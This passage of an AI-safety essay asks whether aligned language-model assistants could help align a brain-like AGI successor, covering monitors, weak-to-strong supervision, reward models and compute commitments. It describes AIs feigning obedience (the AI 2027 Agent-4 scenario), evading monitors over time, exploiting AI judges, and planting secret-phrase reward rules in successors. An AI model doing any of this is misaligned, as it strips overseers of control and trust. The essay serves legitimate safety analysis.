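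Kokotajlo suspects that the people in charge will hand off trust too early and decisions too late. Trusting AIs too early would allow them to take over, and insisting on human approval for everything would slow down the work that might reduce the danger. One of the Redwood essay's writers replied that handing off trust could be right even with a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. Kokotajlo accepted that possibility but did not want people to start treating it as normal.

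### Byrnes's objections to AI overseers

"Amplified oversight" means using weaker but trusted AIs to supervise, test or train stronger AIs that people don't yet trust. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes gives three reasons to think it will help little with brain-like AGI.

He begins with the shortage of suitable overseers because he doubts that language models are competent or that even a weak brain-like AGI is trustworthy.

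Overseeing a stronger AI could also corrupt the overseer. Byrnes imagines a trusted AI at "level 6" supervising one at "level 7". As the stronger AI learns, it discovers new options and new ways of describing the world, which may change what it wants. The overseer has to learn the same things to judge what the stronger AI is doing, so its own motives may change in the same way.

Byrnes's remaining objection is to spot checks, in which a slow but trusted AI might examine 0.1% of a stronger AI's decisions and take plenty of time over each. He argues that if the stronger AI has spent six months planning a new company, every decision depends on what it learned along the way. Suppose it made 10,000 decisions and the overseer picks ten. Checking them would take ten hours if each made sense by itself and took an hour. But if the overseer first has to learn what the stronger AI learned, checking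 even one late decision could mean redoing months of work.

An overseer could avoid this by following the project from the first day. But a language model with fixed weights would have to rely on notes to do so, and an overseer that kept learning would be exposed to the corruption that Byrnes describes.

### What trusted monitors could still do

Byrnes's objections apply best to judging whether the successor's plans are good, but some dangerous actions are much easier to recognise. An overseer doesn't need to understand a company's strategy to notice that the successor is sending a copy of its weights to an outside computer or editing its own reward function. Developers can help by routing all network traffic through one channel and requiring approval for any code change.

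They can also limit corruption by replacing overseers often. They could restore a language model from the same tested version every morning, so that nothing it learned from the successor accumulated. The fresh copy would have little information about the project, but it might not need much to recognise a forbidden action. Another overseer could follow the project for longer, while fresh copies checked its reports for signs that its standards had changed.

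Redwood Research mentions using an aligned AI of roughly human ability to control a superhuman one, and the related possibility of using monitors to check a network's internals for deceptive reasoning. Neither would be enough for people to defer fully to the superhuman AI. A monitor can block an unauthorised transfer, but it can't determine whether the superhuman AI's advice on overall AI safety strategy is good. Greenblatt argues more generally in *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* that fairly weak AIs may remain important once much stronger ones exist.

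Monitoring stops working once an AI is capable enough. The AI 2040 roadmap calls the most capable AI that people can still control "Max-C", and notes that the limit may be the point past which controlling an AI takes more effort than its work is worth. If the successor stayed below that limit for a year, assistants could test it, and people could use what it produced. If it went from unimpressive to superintelligent in one training run, as Byrnes thinks possible, monitors might have only days to find anything.

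### Experiments with weak supervisors

Researchers have studied weak supervision mostly in language models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), part of OpenAI's superalignment programme, Burns and colleagues trained a stronger model on examples labelled by a weaker one. The stronger model consistently outperformed its supervisor, according to *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025).

A common measure is the share of the gap between the two models that training closes. Suppose that the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and that the strong model would get 90% if it trained on correct answers. If it gets 78% after training on the weak model's answers, it has closed

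(78 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 60%

of the gap.

A student can surpass its teacher in this way if it fails to learn the teacher's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* cites theoretical work in which the improvement depends on how much the two models disagree. For example, a weak model might mislabel one film review in five for no consistent reason. A strong model that can already tell praise from criticism will learn to sort the reviews into favourable and unfavourable, because that rule fits the labels better than any other simple rule. But if the weak model always labels sarcasm as praise, the strong model can learn that mistake too.

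This explanation depends on the strong model's prior knowledge. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), which analyses how a strong model learns to estimate rewards from a weak one, assumes that the strong model has learned something about each task in pretraining. A brain-like AGI would not have been through pretraining, though it might learn the same concepts from experience. It would then have concepts of both honesty and what its overseer approves of. The overseer's approval fits every label, including the mistaken ones, and a planner that works for reward has a strong incentive to notice this.

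*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lets the strong model decide when it needs the weak model's labels. The paper acknowledges that its models differed only in size, whereas future ones may also differ in how they reason and plan. It also cites earlier evidence of "weak-to-strong deception", in which a strong model behaves well only where the weak one can judge it.

Using several supervisors can help when one of them is unreliable on new material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a strong model learned how much weight to give each of several weak ones. It usually gave the most weight to the best one, without information about which one that was. Training began with examples on which all the weak models agreed, so if several assistants shared an error about brain-like AGI, a successor trained this way would learn that error first.

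These experiments make it plausible that weaker assistants can train a stronger language model. They are much less informative about a successor that learns differently and might gain something by misleading the assistants.

### Tests that go out of date

If a language model with fixed weights fails at a task after developers have tried hard to get its best performance, it will probably still fail next month, unless someone gives it better tools or instructions. A brain-like successor would keep learning. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that such a system might not understand something during a test but figure it out later.

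Suppose that the successor can't get past its monitors on the day of the test, but has a 5% chance each week of working out how. The chance that it has done so is 40% after ten weeks and 93% after a year. The result expires sooner if many copies share what they learn. With 1,000 copies, each of which has only a 0.1% chance per week, at least one will succeed in the first week with a probability of

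1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%,

and the others could learn the method from it.

Developers could retest every week, so no result was more than a week old. But the successor might also learn what the tests look like and hide what it could do. Freezing its weights would keep results valid for longer, but would stop it from learning, the ability that made it more useful than a language model. As a compromise, developers could let a few closely watched copies learn and give the other copies each update only after testing it. If the copies learned for one week and then waited three weeks for the tests, the successor would improve at about a quarter of its natural speed, a delay that competitors might not accept.

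Tests of motives go out of date too. In Byrnes's view, an AI with good intentions at one moment becomes a different AI as it runs. Redwood Research's strategy relies on testing behaviour, once developers have dealt with scheming and other sources of misleading results. It assumes that ordinary changes over time are unlikely to make good tests seriously misleading. That is reasonable for assistants whose weights don't change, although the essay's goal is for their alignment to survive the equivalent of decades of work. It is much harder to defend for a successor that keeps rewriting what it knows. Evidence that justified the handoff to the assistants might therefore not justify the handoff to the successor.

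### The assistant as the source of reward

If nobody can write a reward function that makes an AI care about people, an assistant might supply the reward itself. Language models can already recognise kindness and deception in many situations that no programmer has listed, and developers already use some models to rate the answers of others. For a brain-like successor, the procedure could work like this:

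1. People describe the behaviour they want and test the assistant's judgement on cases they have already decided.
2. The successor acts, and software records what it does.
3. The assistant reads the record and returns a number, perhaps +1 for honest help and −10 for deception.
4. The successor's learning algorithm treats this number as its reward. The critic adjusts its estimates of the plans and situations that led to it.
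5. The successor prefers plans that its critic expects to score well.
6. People review a sample of the scores and correct the assistant's mistakes.

This could work well while the successor was weak. Mistakes in the judge matter more as the successor considers more plans. Suppose that honest plans score up to 90, and that one plan in a million is harmful but fools the assistant into giving it 100. A learner that tries 100 plans at random has a 0.01% chance of finding one of these. A planner that considers ten million has a chance of

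1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%,

and it will choose that plan if its critic has learned to predict the assistant's scores accurately. The assistant is equally reliable in both cases.

A strong planner would also search deliberately for high scores. Its world model would include the assistant, so it could imagine a report, predict the score and revise the report before submitting it. It might learn that the assistant accepts certain excuses or skims long records. It could take harmful actions where the software doesn't record them, or insert text that misleads the assistant about what happened. Eventually it might take control of the computer that runs the assistant, just as it might seize a reward button.

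Developers of language models can limit such damage by keeping a model close to its pretrained version. A brain-like AGI would have no well-behaved version to stay close to. Byrnes expects that learning strong enough to make it competent would also lead it to find the assistant's mistakes.

If researchers could translate the successor's plans into something the assistant understood, the assistant could judge those plans as well as the successor's actions. It could then penalise a harmful plan before the successor acted, and it would recognise more kinds of harm than a simple detector. But the successor's learning would also favour ways of thinking that the assistant misread. Updating the assistant might correct some of its errors, but would risk the corruption that Byrnes expects in overseers. If researchers left it unchanged, its errors would stay fixed and the successor could discover them.

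Byrnes expects a good reward function to look like readable code rather than a trained judge. Assistants could still help write it by searching for behaviour that a proposed function would reward but people would reject. Programmers could then fix the function before a strong planner used it. An error in the assistant's judgement would be a flaw in a proposal that people could examine, rather than something the successor was learning to exploit.

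### Whether values carry across architectures

Developers can't copy an assistant's values directly into a brain-like successor, because those values depend on weights that have no counterpart in the new design. Having the successor read what the assistant writes wouldn't be enough either, since a reward-driven planner does not adopt values just by learning about them.

Values might still pass between AIs by accident. Cloud and colleagues found such an effect in 2025, in experiments described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). For example, they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no mention of cats. The student sometimes acquired the obsession and named cats when asked for its favourite animal.

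Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Traits passed only between models that shared a base model.

A toy network shows how this could happen. It has two weights, both zero at first. Its answer about numbers is the sum of the weights, and its liking for cats is the first weight. The teacher is a copy with 1 added to the first weight, so its number answer also rises by 1. When the student, which starts as the original network, learns to give the same number answer, training raises both of its weights to 0.5, so its liking for cats also rises to 0.5. If the liking for cats depended instead on a third weight that didn't affect the number answer, training on the teacher's numbers would leave it unchanged.

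If the effect does depend on a shared starting point, an assistant is unlikely to pass hidden traits to a brain-like successor through harmless-looking data. Its flaws would then have one less way to spread, and so would its good qualities. The experiments don't rule out other routes, such as open teaching or rewards, which they didn't test. None of the students was a planner that learned from reward. The 2026 paper, as its title indicates, also attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. The effect may therefore depend on how developers train the student and on which model they start from.

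The finding matters more for the assistants, because if one writes training data for another with the same base model, a flaw could pass between them even if reviewers see nothing wrong with the data. Developers who wanted one assistant to check another would have a reason to choose assistants with different base models.

Researchers might have more success transferring concepts. Two AIs that learn about the same world may both form a concept of deception. An assistant could help find the successor's version, perhaps by comparing how the two AIs respond to thousands of examples, and programmers could then make the successor's reward depend on it. The two concepts might still differ in cases that neither AI had encountered.

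### Assistants that steer the successor

An assistant that helps build the successor could try to give it the assistant's own goals. Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* recounts the scenario in *AI 2027*, where a company runs many thousands of copies of an AI called Agent-4 in its data centres. Agent-4 is better than people at programming and computer security, helps protect the network it runs on, and advises the company's leaders. In September 2027, its work includes designing and aligning Agent-5, which uses a better architecture that Agent-4 discovered by itself.

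In the ending where AIs take over, Kokotajlo places the point of no return at around this time. Agent-4 and its descendants keep pretending to be obedient for months, while executives and politicians argue and issue orders that the AIs carry out. The scenario shows how people could lose control at the design stage and not notice until much later, though it is invented and so doesn't show that this is likely.

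A change of architecture would also make things harder for a scheming assistant. To give the successor the assistant's own goals, the assistant would have to solve the alignment problem for those goals. If it didn't know how to make a reward-driven planner care about people, it might not know how to make one care about Agent-4 either. A scheming assistant that understood this might prefer to delay the successor, which could threaten the assistant as well as people.

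The assistant could also settle for something easier, such as adding a rule that gives the successor extra reward for obeying messages with a secret phrase, or choosing training situations in which the successor is always rewarded for helping it. If the assistant only wanted to prevent people from controlling the successor, it could weaken people's tests of the successor and leave the successor's goals to chance.

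An honest assistant could influence the successor too. If it supplied the reward, it might give higher scores to plans that resembled its own way of working. Over millions of scores, a slight preference would shape what the successor learned, and reviewers who looked at one score at a time would probably not notice it.

People could make steering harder by separating the jobs. One assistant could write the reward function, another from a different company could look for hidden effects, and people could train small learners with and without each suspicious line to see how their behaviour changed. Checking is easiest if the reward function is as short as Byrnes hopes, because a group of programmers could then read it in full. They might not be able to tell whether the code would produce compassion, but they would have a fair chance of spotting a rule about a secret phrase. If the code instead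 used a trained assistant's score, such a rule could be hidden in the assistant's billions of weights.

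## Whether the help would go to safety, and what today's work adds

An assistant works on whatever its users ask for, so even a competent and honest one may do very little safety research. In February 2026, a reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argued that if relatively harmless but still very powerful language models help to invent dangerous reinforcement learners, people will also have the models' help in making those learners safe. The reader conceded that companies might have a commercial motive to scale up the new learners before anyone had done enough safety work.

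Byrnes replied that the world already has "very powerful" humans who could do the work, but that they are overwhelmingly uninterested. He guessed that perhaps 1,000 times as much money and effort goes into making reinforcement learners more powerful as into making them safe. He saw no reason for this to change if language models did the research, though he would welcome ideas for making a world full of language models wiser than today's world.

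The figure of 1,000 is a rough guess, but Byrnes has given some evidence of neglect. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he says that LeCun, Sutton and Silver, and Jeff Hawkins have published only cursory, flawed analyses of what should motivate their AIs. He counts these among the better cases because most researchers in the area offer no proposal. He also published a critique of LeCun's plan and says that LeCun never answered it. This is one critic's view of people he disagrees with, and Byrnes himself reports that LeCun still insists his plan is good.

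*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Byrnes thinks probably more than 95% of people in alignment, safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. If that share applies to the technical researchers, about 30 of them expect something else.

### Whether cheap labour would change the ratio

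Some of the imbalance comes from what people like to work on, and assistants would remove that part. A researcher who finds reward functions dull will not spend a career on them, but nobody has to persuade an assistant to work on them. A charity with five employees could also rent thousands of copies of an assistant.

Safety research could therefore grow severalfold even if the ratio of capability to safety research stayed the same. Greenblatt's scenario has three million years of AI labour per year. If capability research got 1,000 times as much of this as safety research, safety would still get about 3,000 years of labour per year, five times as much as the technical safety field had in 2025.

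Extra labour may also help a neglected field more than a crowded one. For example, a hundredfold increase in labour might make safety research 10 times as fast but capability research only 4 times as fast, because somebody is already working on most of the good ideas in capabilities. Safety research would then speed up more than capability research even if the division of labour between them stayed the same. The opposite could happen if progress in safety depends on a few difficult concepts that assistants can't supply.

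### How much faster safety research would have to go

Equal help for safety and capability research need not change which finishes first. Suppose that at today's pace, making a brain-like AGI safe would take ten years and building a dangerous one would take six. Without assistants, the safety work would finish four years after the capability work. If assistants made both kinds of research four times as fast, capability would take 1.5 years and safety 2.5, so safety would still finish a year too late.

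If safety needs *S* years and capability *C*, and assistants speed them up by factors of *s* and *c*, safety is ready in time only when

S/s ≤ C/c, which means s/c ≥ S/C.

Here S/C is 10/6, so assistants must speed up safety research at least 1.67 times as much as capability research. The neglected field in the example above gained 2.5 times as much, which would be enough, since safety research would take one year and capability research 1.5 years.

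A leading group that waited for the safety work would give up about the same lead whether that work was four years late without assistants or one year late with them, if its competitors had assistants too. Those competitors would do as much capability research in one year as they would otherwise have done in four. Equal help to safety and capability research is more valuable if governments can agree on a halt, because a one-year halt is probably easier to negotiate than a four-year one.

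The later assistants arrive, the more they have to speed up safety relative to capability. After four years of unaided work on both, safety would need six more years and capability two, so assistants would have to speed up safety three times as much. Starting safety work early makes this imbalance smaller. If people finished four of the ten years of safety work before anyone began building the successor, safety and capability would each have six years left, and equal help would let them finish at the same time.

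A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt AI development, has discussed these speeds with Greenblatt. If language models don't improve much beyond their present level, the MIRI researcher gives about a 70% chance that they will speed up the founding of a new paradigm by at most two or three times. On the figures above, safety research would then have to go 3.3 to 5 times as fast. The researcher sees no reason to expect models to help safety research as much as capability research, and thinks safety will probably gain ground only if capability research stops or stalls.

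Greenblatt thought spending a fifth of resources on safety would probably be enough. He assumed the assistants were better than top human experts, tried hard even on work that nobody could check, and started before the AIs they were studying became vastly superhuman. He added that such assistants might recommend a different split or look for ways to buy time. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people will get assistants like these.

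### Whether capability research is easier to automate

A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research because its success is easier to measure. People can measure it by the revenue AI brings in, and later by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces, but they have to rely on their own fallible judgement to assess alignment. Capability researchers can also recover from a failure and try again. The reader thought these differences might be inherent to the two subjects, so that no amount of effort could change them. Carlsmith answered that this was very possible. He thinks restraint on capability research, probably including laws, is extremely important even if people succeed in automating alignment research.

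A difference in how much of the work assistants can do would have a large effect. Say that they make 90% of capability research and 60% of safety research ten times as fast. In the example, capability would then take

6 × (0.1 + 0.09) = 1.14 years,

and safety would take

10 × (0.4 + 0.06) = 4.6 years.

Safety work would finish about three and a half years late, hardly better than without assistants. The assistants would have sped up safety work by a factor of 2.2 and capability work by a factor of 5.3.

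Carlsmith thinks the difference is smaller for much of alignment research, which he compares to ordinary science. Another reader gave an example of the thinking that ordinary science requires. One set of experiments suggested that a neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, takes about one millisecond to be reabsorbed, and another suggested about ten. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. Somebody had to realise that one method was actually measuring how quickly the chemical cleared the gap between the cells. Companies that sell assistants to laboratories will want the assistants to notice such things, and the same skill would help with alignment.

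The reader doubted that this would be enough. People can usually check an assistant's claim that a particular idea is missing, but they can't check its claim that nothing is missing. The reader had already seen models approve an analysis without mentioning that it rested on a confusion.

Byrnes also argued that in most sciences, people who work out the truth from hints and indirect evidence can go on to collect evidence so direct that everyone else has to agree. Supporters of plate tectonics, for example, could go to the middle of the Atlantic for another line of evidence. Philosophers can't collect such direct evidence, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them may even get to hire their successors. If alignment research resembles philosophy in this way, a company could fund a great deal of it and still not know which results to use.

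### When safety research also advances capability

Some safety research also makes AI more capable, which reduces the advantage of doing more of it. Suppose a company spends 20 of every 100 hours of AI labour on safety and 80 on capability. If an hour of safety work advances capability half as much as an hour of capability work, capability gets the equivalent of 90 hours. If the company raises safety's share to 50 hours, capability still gets the equivalent of 75. Safety work has grown 2.5 times, while the effective work on capability has fallen by only a sixth. The ratio of safety to capability work therefore triples, rather than quadrupling as it would without this spillover.

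*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to study how a company might divide its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, if developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts that chance to 51%. A 25% chance falls to 14%. The company in the model loses little by committing to a fixed share for safety before it knows which methods will work, unless safety research also advances capability.

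This result supports setting aside assistants' labour for the successor before anyone knows what the work will be. But the model assumes a single company under a regulator, and that safety research reduces later danger. If companies spent the extra computing power on methods that work only for language models, the successor might be no safer.

The amount of spillover depends on the research. Training assistants to report honestly and finish what they start makes them more useful to everyone, including people trying to invent the successor. Byrnes's work on social instincts probably has less spillover, because it concerns the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the learning algorithm he thinks AI lacks is in the cortex. However, Byrnes remarks in *My AGI safety research* that practically everyone working on safe AGI thinks many of their colleagues' projects would make things worse if they succeeded.

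### Who would build the successor, and with what help

The argument for assistants also depends on who builds the successor. Because Byrnes expects training to need very few chips, *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that tens of thousands of groups worldwide will be able to train a superintelligence once people know the method. Most of these groups would not be companies with an alignment team.

Byrnes also expects the first superintelligence to be able to overpower or outbid all its competitors if it chooses to. He considers this terrifying but sees no way to avoid it. If he is right, the outcome depends mostly on whether the first builder uses trustworthy assistants well. If several groups build superintelligence at about the same time and none can stop the others, they may all have to be careful. If each group independently has a 90% chance of being careful, the chance that they all are is about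 35% for ten groups and 0.5% for 50.

Nearly any group could rent an assistant, so access is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A group that wanted to keep its algorithm secret might refuse to send it to another company's computers, and would then have to use a model it could run itself. A more serious difficulty is that the builders may not think they have a safety problem. According to Byrnes, almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models already describes the work in safety-sounding terms such as "controllability" or "robustness". He thinks they are generally sincere but mistaken, and that they will convince their colleagues and regulators too. Public campaigns against language models may help these builders, since they can agree that language models are bad and present their own work as the alternative.

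An honest assistant might still reach builders who never ask about safety. Somebody inventing a new learning algorithm would probably use an assistant for the programming, and it could warn them that their reward function would teach an AI to break rules when nobody was looking. The assistant would have to understand the problem and volunteer an unwelcome warning, and the builder would have to listen. A builder who got tired of the warnings could switch to a different model.

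If language models build the successor, their alignment matters more directly, but it may not be enough. One commenter expects the first AGIs to be language models that are aligned well enough not to kill everyone, but thinks this will reduce the long-term risk only if those AGIs establish reliable controls on what gets built next. Otherwise, in this view, they will build other AIs that lack their unusual good behaviour. The commenter sees no sign that they would be better placed than people to delay that.

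### What the companies have promised and done

AI companies have made many promises about safety, and some of the earlier ones did not last. For example, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment project, and both of the project's leaders now work elsewhere.

In 2026 the companies went further, at least in words. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that Altman agreed the industry needs to "pace the frontier". OpenAI indicated it would support giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* as a set of voluntary commitments.

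OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence than any of these statements, because holding back a product costs money. But OpenAI could see that the model had misbehaved, whereas a company developing a brain-like AGI might see nothing wrong until late in the process.

The promises also fit the successor poorly. The proposed agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic covers models that are already on sale, but Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to become superintelligent before anyone sells it. The AGI's developers also might not include any of the signatories.

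Some people want companies to commit to how they divide their computing power, in a way that others could check. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record what they use their chips for and publish the totals. In their illustration, capability research takes 66% of computing power without pacing. With pacing, it takes 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. They argue that companies could cheat with basic accounting, but that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

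If research speed were proportional to computing power, cutting capability research from 66% to 20% would slow it by a factor of 3.3, more than the 1.67 needed for safety in the example. But the rule would apply to large AI companies, not to a small group with ten chips. Even in a company with a million chips, ten would be 0.001% of the total, far below the margin of error. Some customers might also be building the successor, so computing power moved from a company's own research to its customers could still advance capability.

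A more modest proposal, from ptd (2026) in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, is that companies devote a quarter of their computing power to safety once their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. If the danger doubles with every five points, as ptd assumes for simplicity, it would grow about 150-fold before the commitment took effect. In ptd's view, 25% is too little, but companies might accept it and it would set a useful precedent. The trigger is a problem for the successor because a new kind of AI could have unimpressive benchmark scores until shortly before it became dangerous.

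### What companies would do anyway

Assistants may help align the successor, but today's alignment research adds little if companies would have done it anyway for commercial reasons. They have good reasons to do some of it, and a commenter on AI safety gave the example of Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Some people enjoyed Sydney's strange behaviour, but Microsoft would have struggled to win customers if it couldn't control the chatbot. The commenter thought that much of today's alignment research, perhaps most of it, serves this commercial purpose and neglects aligning AI with people's interests generally.

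Commercial pressure is strongest where customers notice a failure and can complain about it.

| What an assistant should do | When customers notice a failure | Would companies work on it anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions | Immediately | Yes |
| Report truthfully whether its code works | When the code breaks | Mostly |
| Admit how unsure it is about an open question | Seldom | Partly |
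| Point out what an analysis is missing | Only if someone else finds it | Less |
| Try hard on research that nobody can grade | Seldom, and only if they are experts | Less |

Greenblatt's experience fits this pattern, since he expects the kinds of faults he saw to last longest in work that is hard to check. Honesty about uncertainty may even lose a company sales, since customers can prefer a confident answer. These are the qualities that research on a brain-like AGI would need most, because people will have little experience to check the assistant against.

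Commercial pressure could solve more of the problem than the table suggests. A drug company that spends years on a wrong hypothesis loses a lot of money, so it will pay for an assistant that admits doubt. Carlsmith expects this kind of demand to solve many of the difficulties of judging AI research. The remaining questions would be closer to philosophy, and few customers would need them answered, such as whether a much faster mind with human instincts would still treat people well.

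Byrnes is more sceptical about the successor itself. He doubts that profit-seeking companies will ever face immediate economic pressure to do the most important kind of alignment research. *Reward button alignment* gives part of his reason. An AI that hid its goals, or one that openly cared only about its reward button, could still make money until it was powerful enough to take over.

### Studying the successor directly

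Someone who wants to make a brain-like AGI safe could also work on that problem now, without relying on assistants. Byrnes's main argument for doing so is that nobody knows what kind of algorithm AGI will use, so different researchers should prepare for different kinds. He considers the brain-like kind far more neglected than language models.

Byrnes expects the people who invent brain-like AGI to have a place in their code for a reward function, and to fill it with obvious choices while their AI is weak. If they realise in time that these choices will not work for a powerful AI, they may search the published research for something better, and he wants them to find clear explanations and workable ideas there. Such research would help even a small group that never used an assistant for safety, provided it recognised the problem and went looking.

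In the toy calculation in *When capabilities work is the safe bet*, direct work like Byrnes's reduces the risk of disaster by nearly five percentage points, compared with about one for making language models safer. But the calculation treats language models and other AIs as separate cases, so it leaves out any help that aligned language models might provide with a different successor.

That help can be included by returning to the earlier invented example, in which raising the probability of trustworthy assistants from 0.5 to 0.6 raised the chance of success by 1.05 percentage points. If companies would have made 80% of this improvement anyway, a researcher who works on it adds only 0.21 points. Now say that people also have a 2% chance of solving the problem without assistants, and that the same researcher could raise this to 2.5% by studying brain-like AGI directly. Success through assistants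 has a 5.25% chance, so the gain is

0.5 × (1 − 0.0525) ≈ 0.47 points,

which is more than twice as much. The two choices are equally good if companies would have made about 55% of the improvement in trust anyway. Below that, working on assistants is better. A researcher who picks work that companies neglect, such as effort on questions nobody can grade, is more likely to be below it.

Direct work may also fail completely. Byrnes compared his alignment research in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud, and acknowledges that the problem may have no solution. But partial results could still help assistants, because each clear paper on the subject gives them more to build on.

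### Preparation that helps either way

Written problem statements are the simplest example of work that would be useful to both people and assistants. Byrnes wrote *Reward Function Design* to help other researchers get up to speed, and a language model can read it too. His plans for 2026 included writing reward functions and training environments in pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) and working out which parts researchers could test in advance. An assistant could start on a problem stated that precisely without first having to guess the question.

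Test environments are useful in a similar way. With a ready-made simulated world that has a reward button, a student could test an idea in an afternoon, and an assistant could test thousands. The environments would also give assistants the quick feedback they seem to need. But the results could mislead both people and assistants if a reward function worked in the simulation only because the learner was too weak to find the function's flaws.

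Researchers could also collect graded examples of good and bad alignment research. Each example might be a proposal for a reward function, with a hidden note explaining the flaw or confirming that experts had found none. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* gives a reason to test human reviewers on these examples: if they miss fairly simple flaws, they will probably miss complicated ones too. In the nearest existing experiment, several teams tried to find out what was wrong with a model that other researchers had tampered with. Developers could also use the graded examples to train assistants to criticise research.

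A small collection would give only a rough measure of how many flaws a reviewer misses. If the true rate is 20%, a test with 25 flawed proposals could easily give a result between about 4% and 36%. With 100, the range narrows to about 12% to 28%. Researchers would also have to keep some examples secret, because future models may train on anything published and then recognise the flaws. Problem statements do not need to be secret, since it helps if future models have read them. Experts who disagree about what a good plan looks like will grade some proposals differently, and for those proposals the disagreement may be the most useful thing to record.

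### When each choice is better

Alignment research on language models is the best choice if assistants are likely to have months or years to study the successor, if language models or the companies that make them will do much of the building, and if the researcher works on something those companies would otherwise neglect. The research is also useful if nothing ever displaces language models.

The case for studying brain-like AGI directly is stronger if the window is short, because assistants would have little time to use whatever trust they had earned. It is also stronger if the successor comes from a small group who never ask an assistant about safety but do read the published research. Direct study also suits people who already know neuroscience or reinforcement learning, since so few others are doing it that one more person is a noticeable addition.

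Preparing problem statements, environments and graded examples is attractive to someone who can't tell which of these situations is more likely. It works best for problems that researchers can already describe clearly, such as an AI that seizes its reward button. It is less useful for questions that still confuse researchers, such as what would happen if a brain-like AGI had human social instincts. Somebody has to make progress on those questions before researchers have anything precise to give an assistant.
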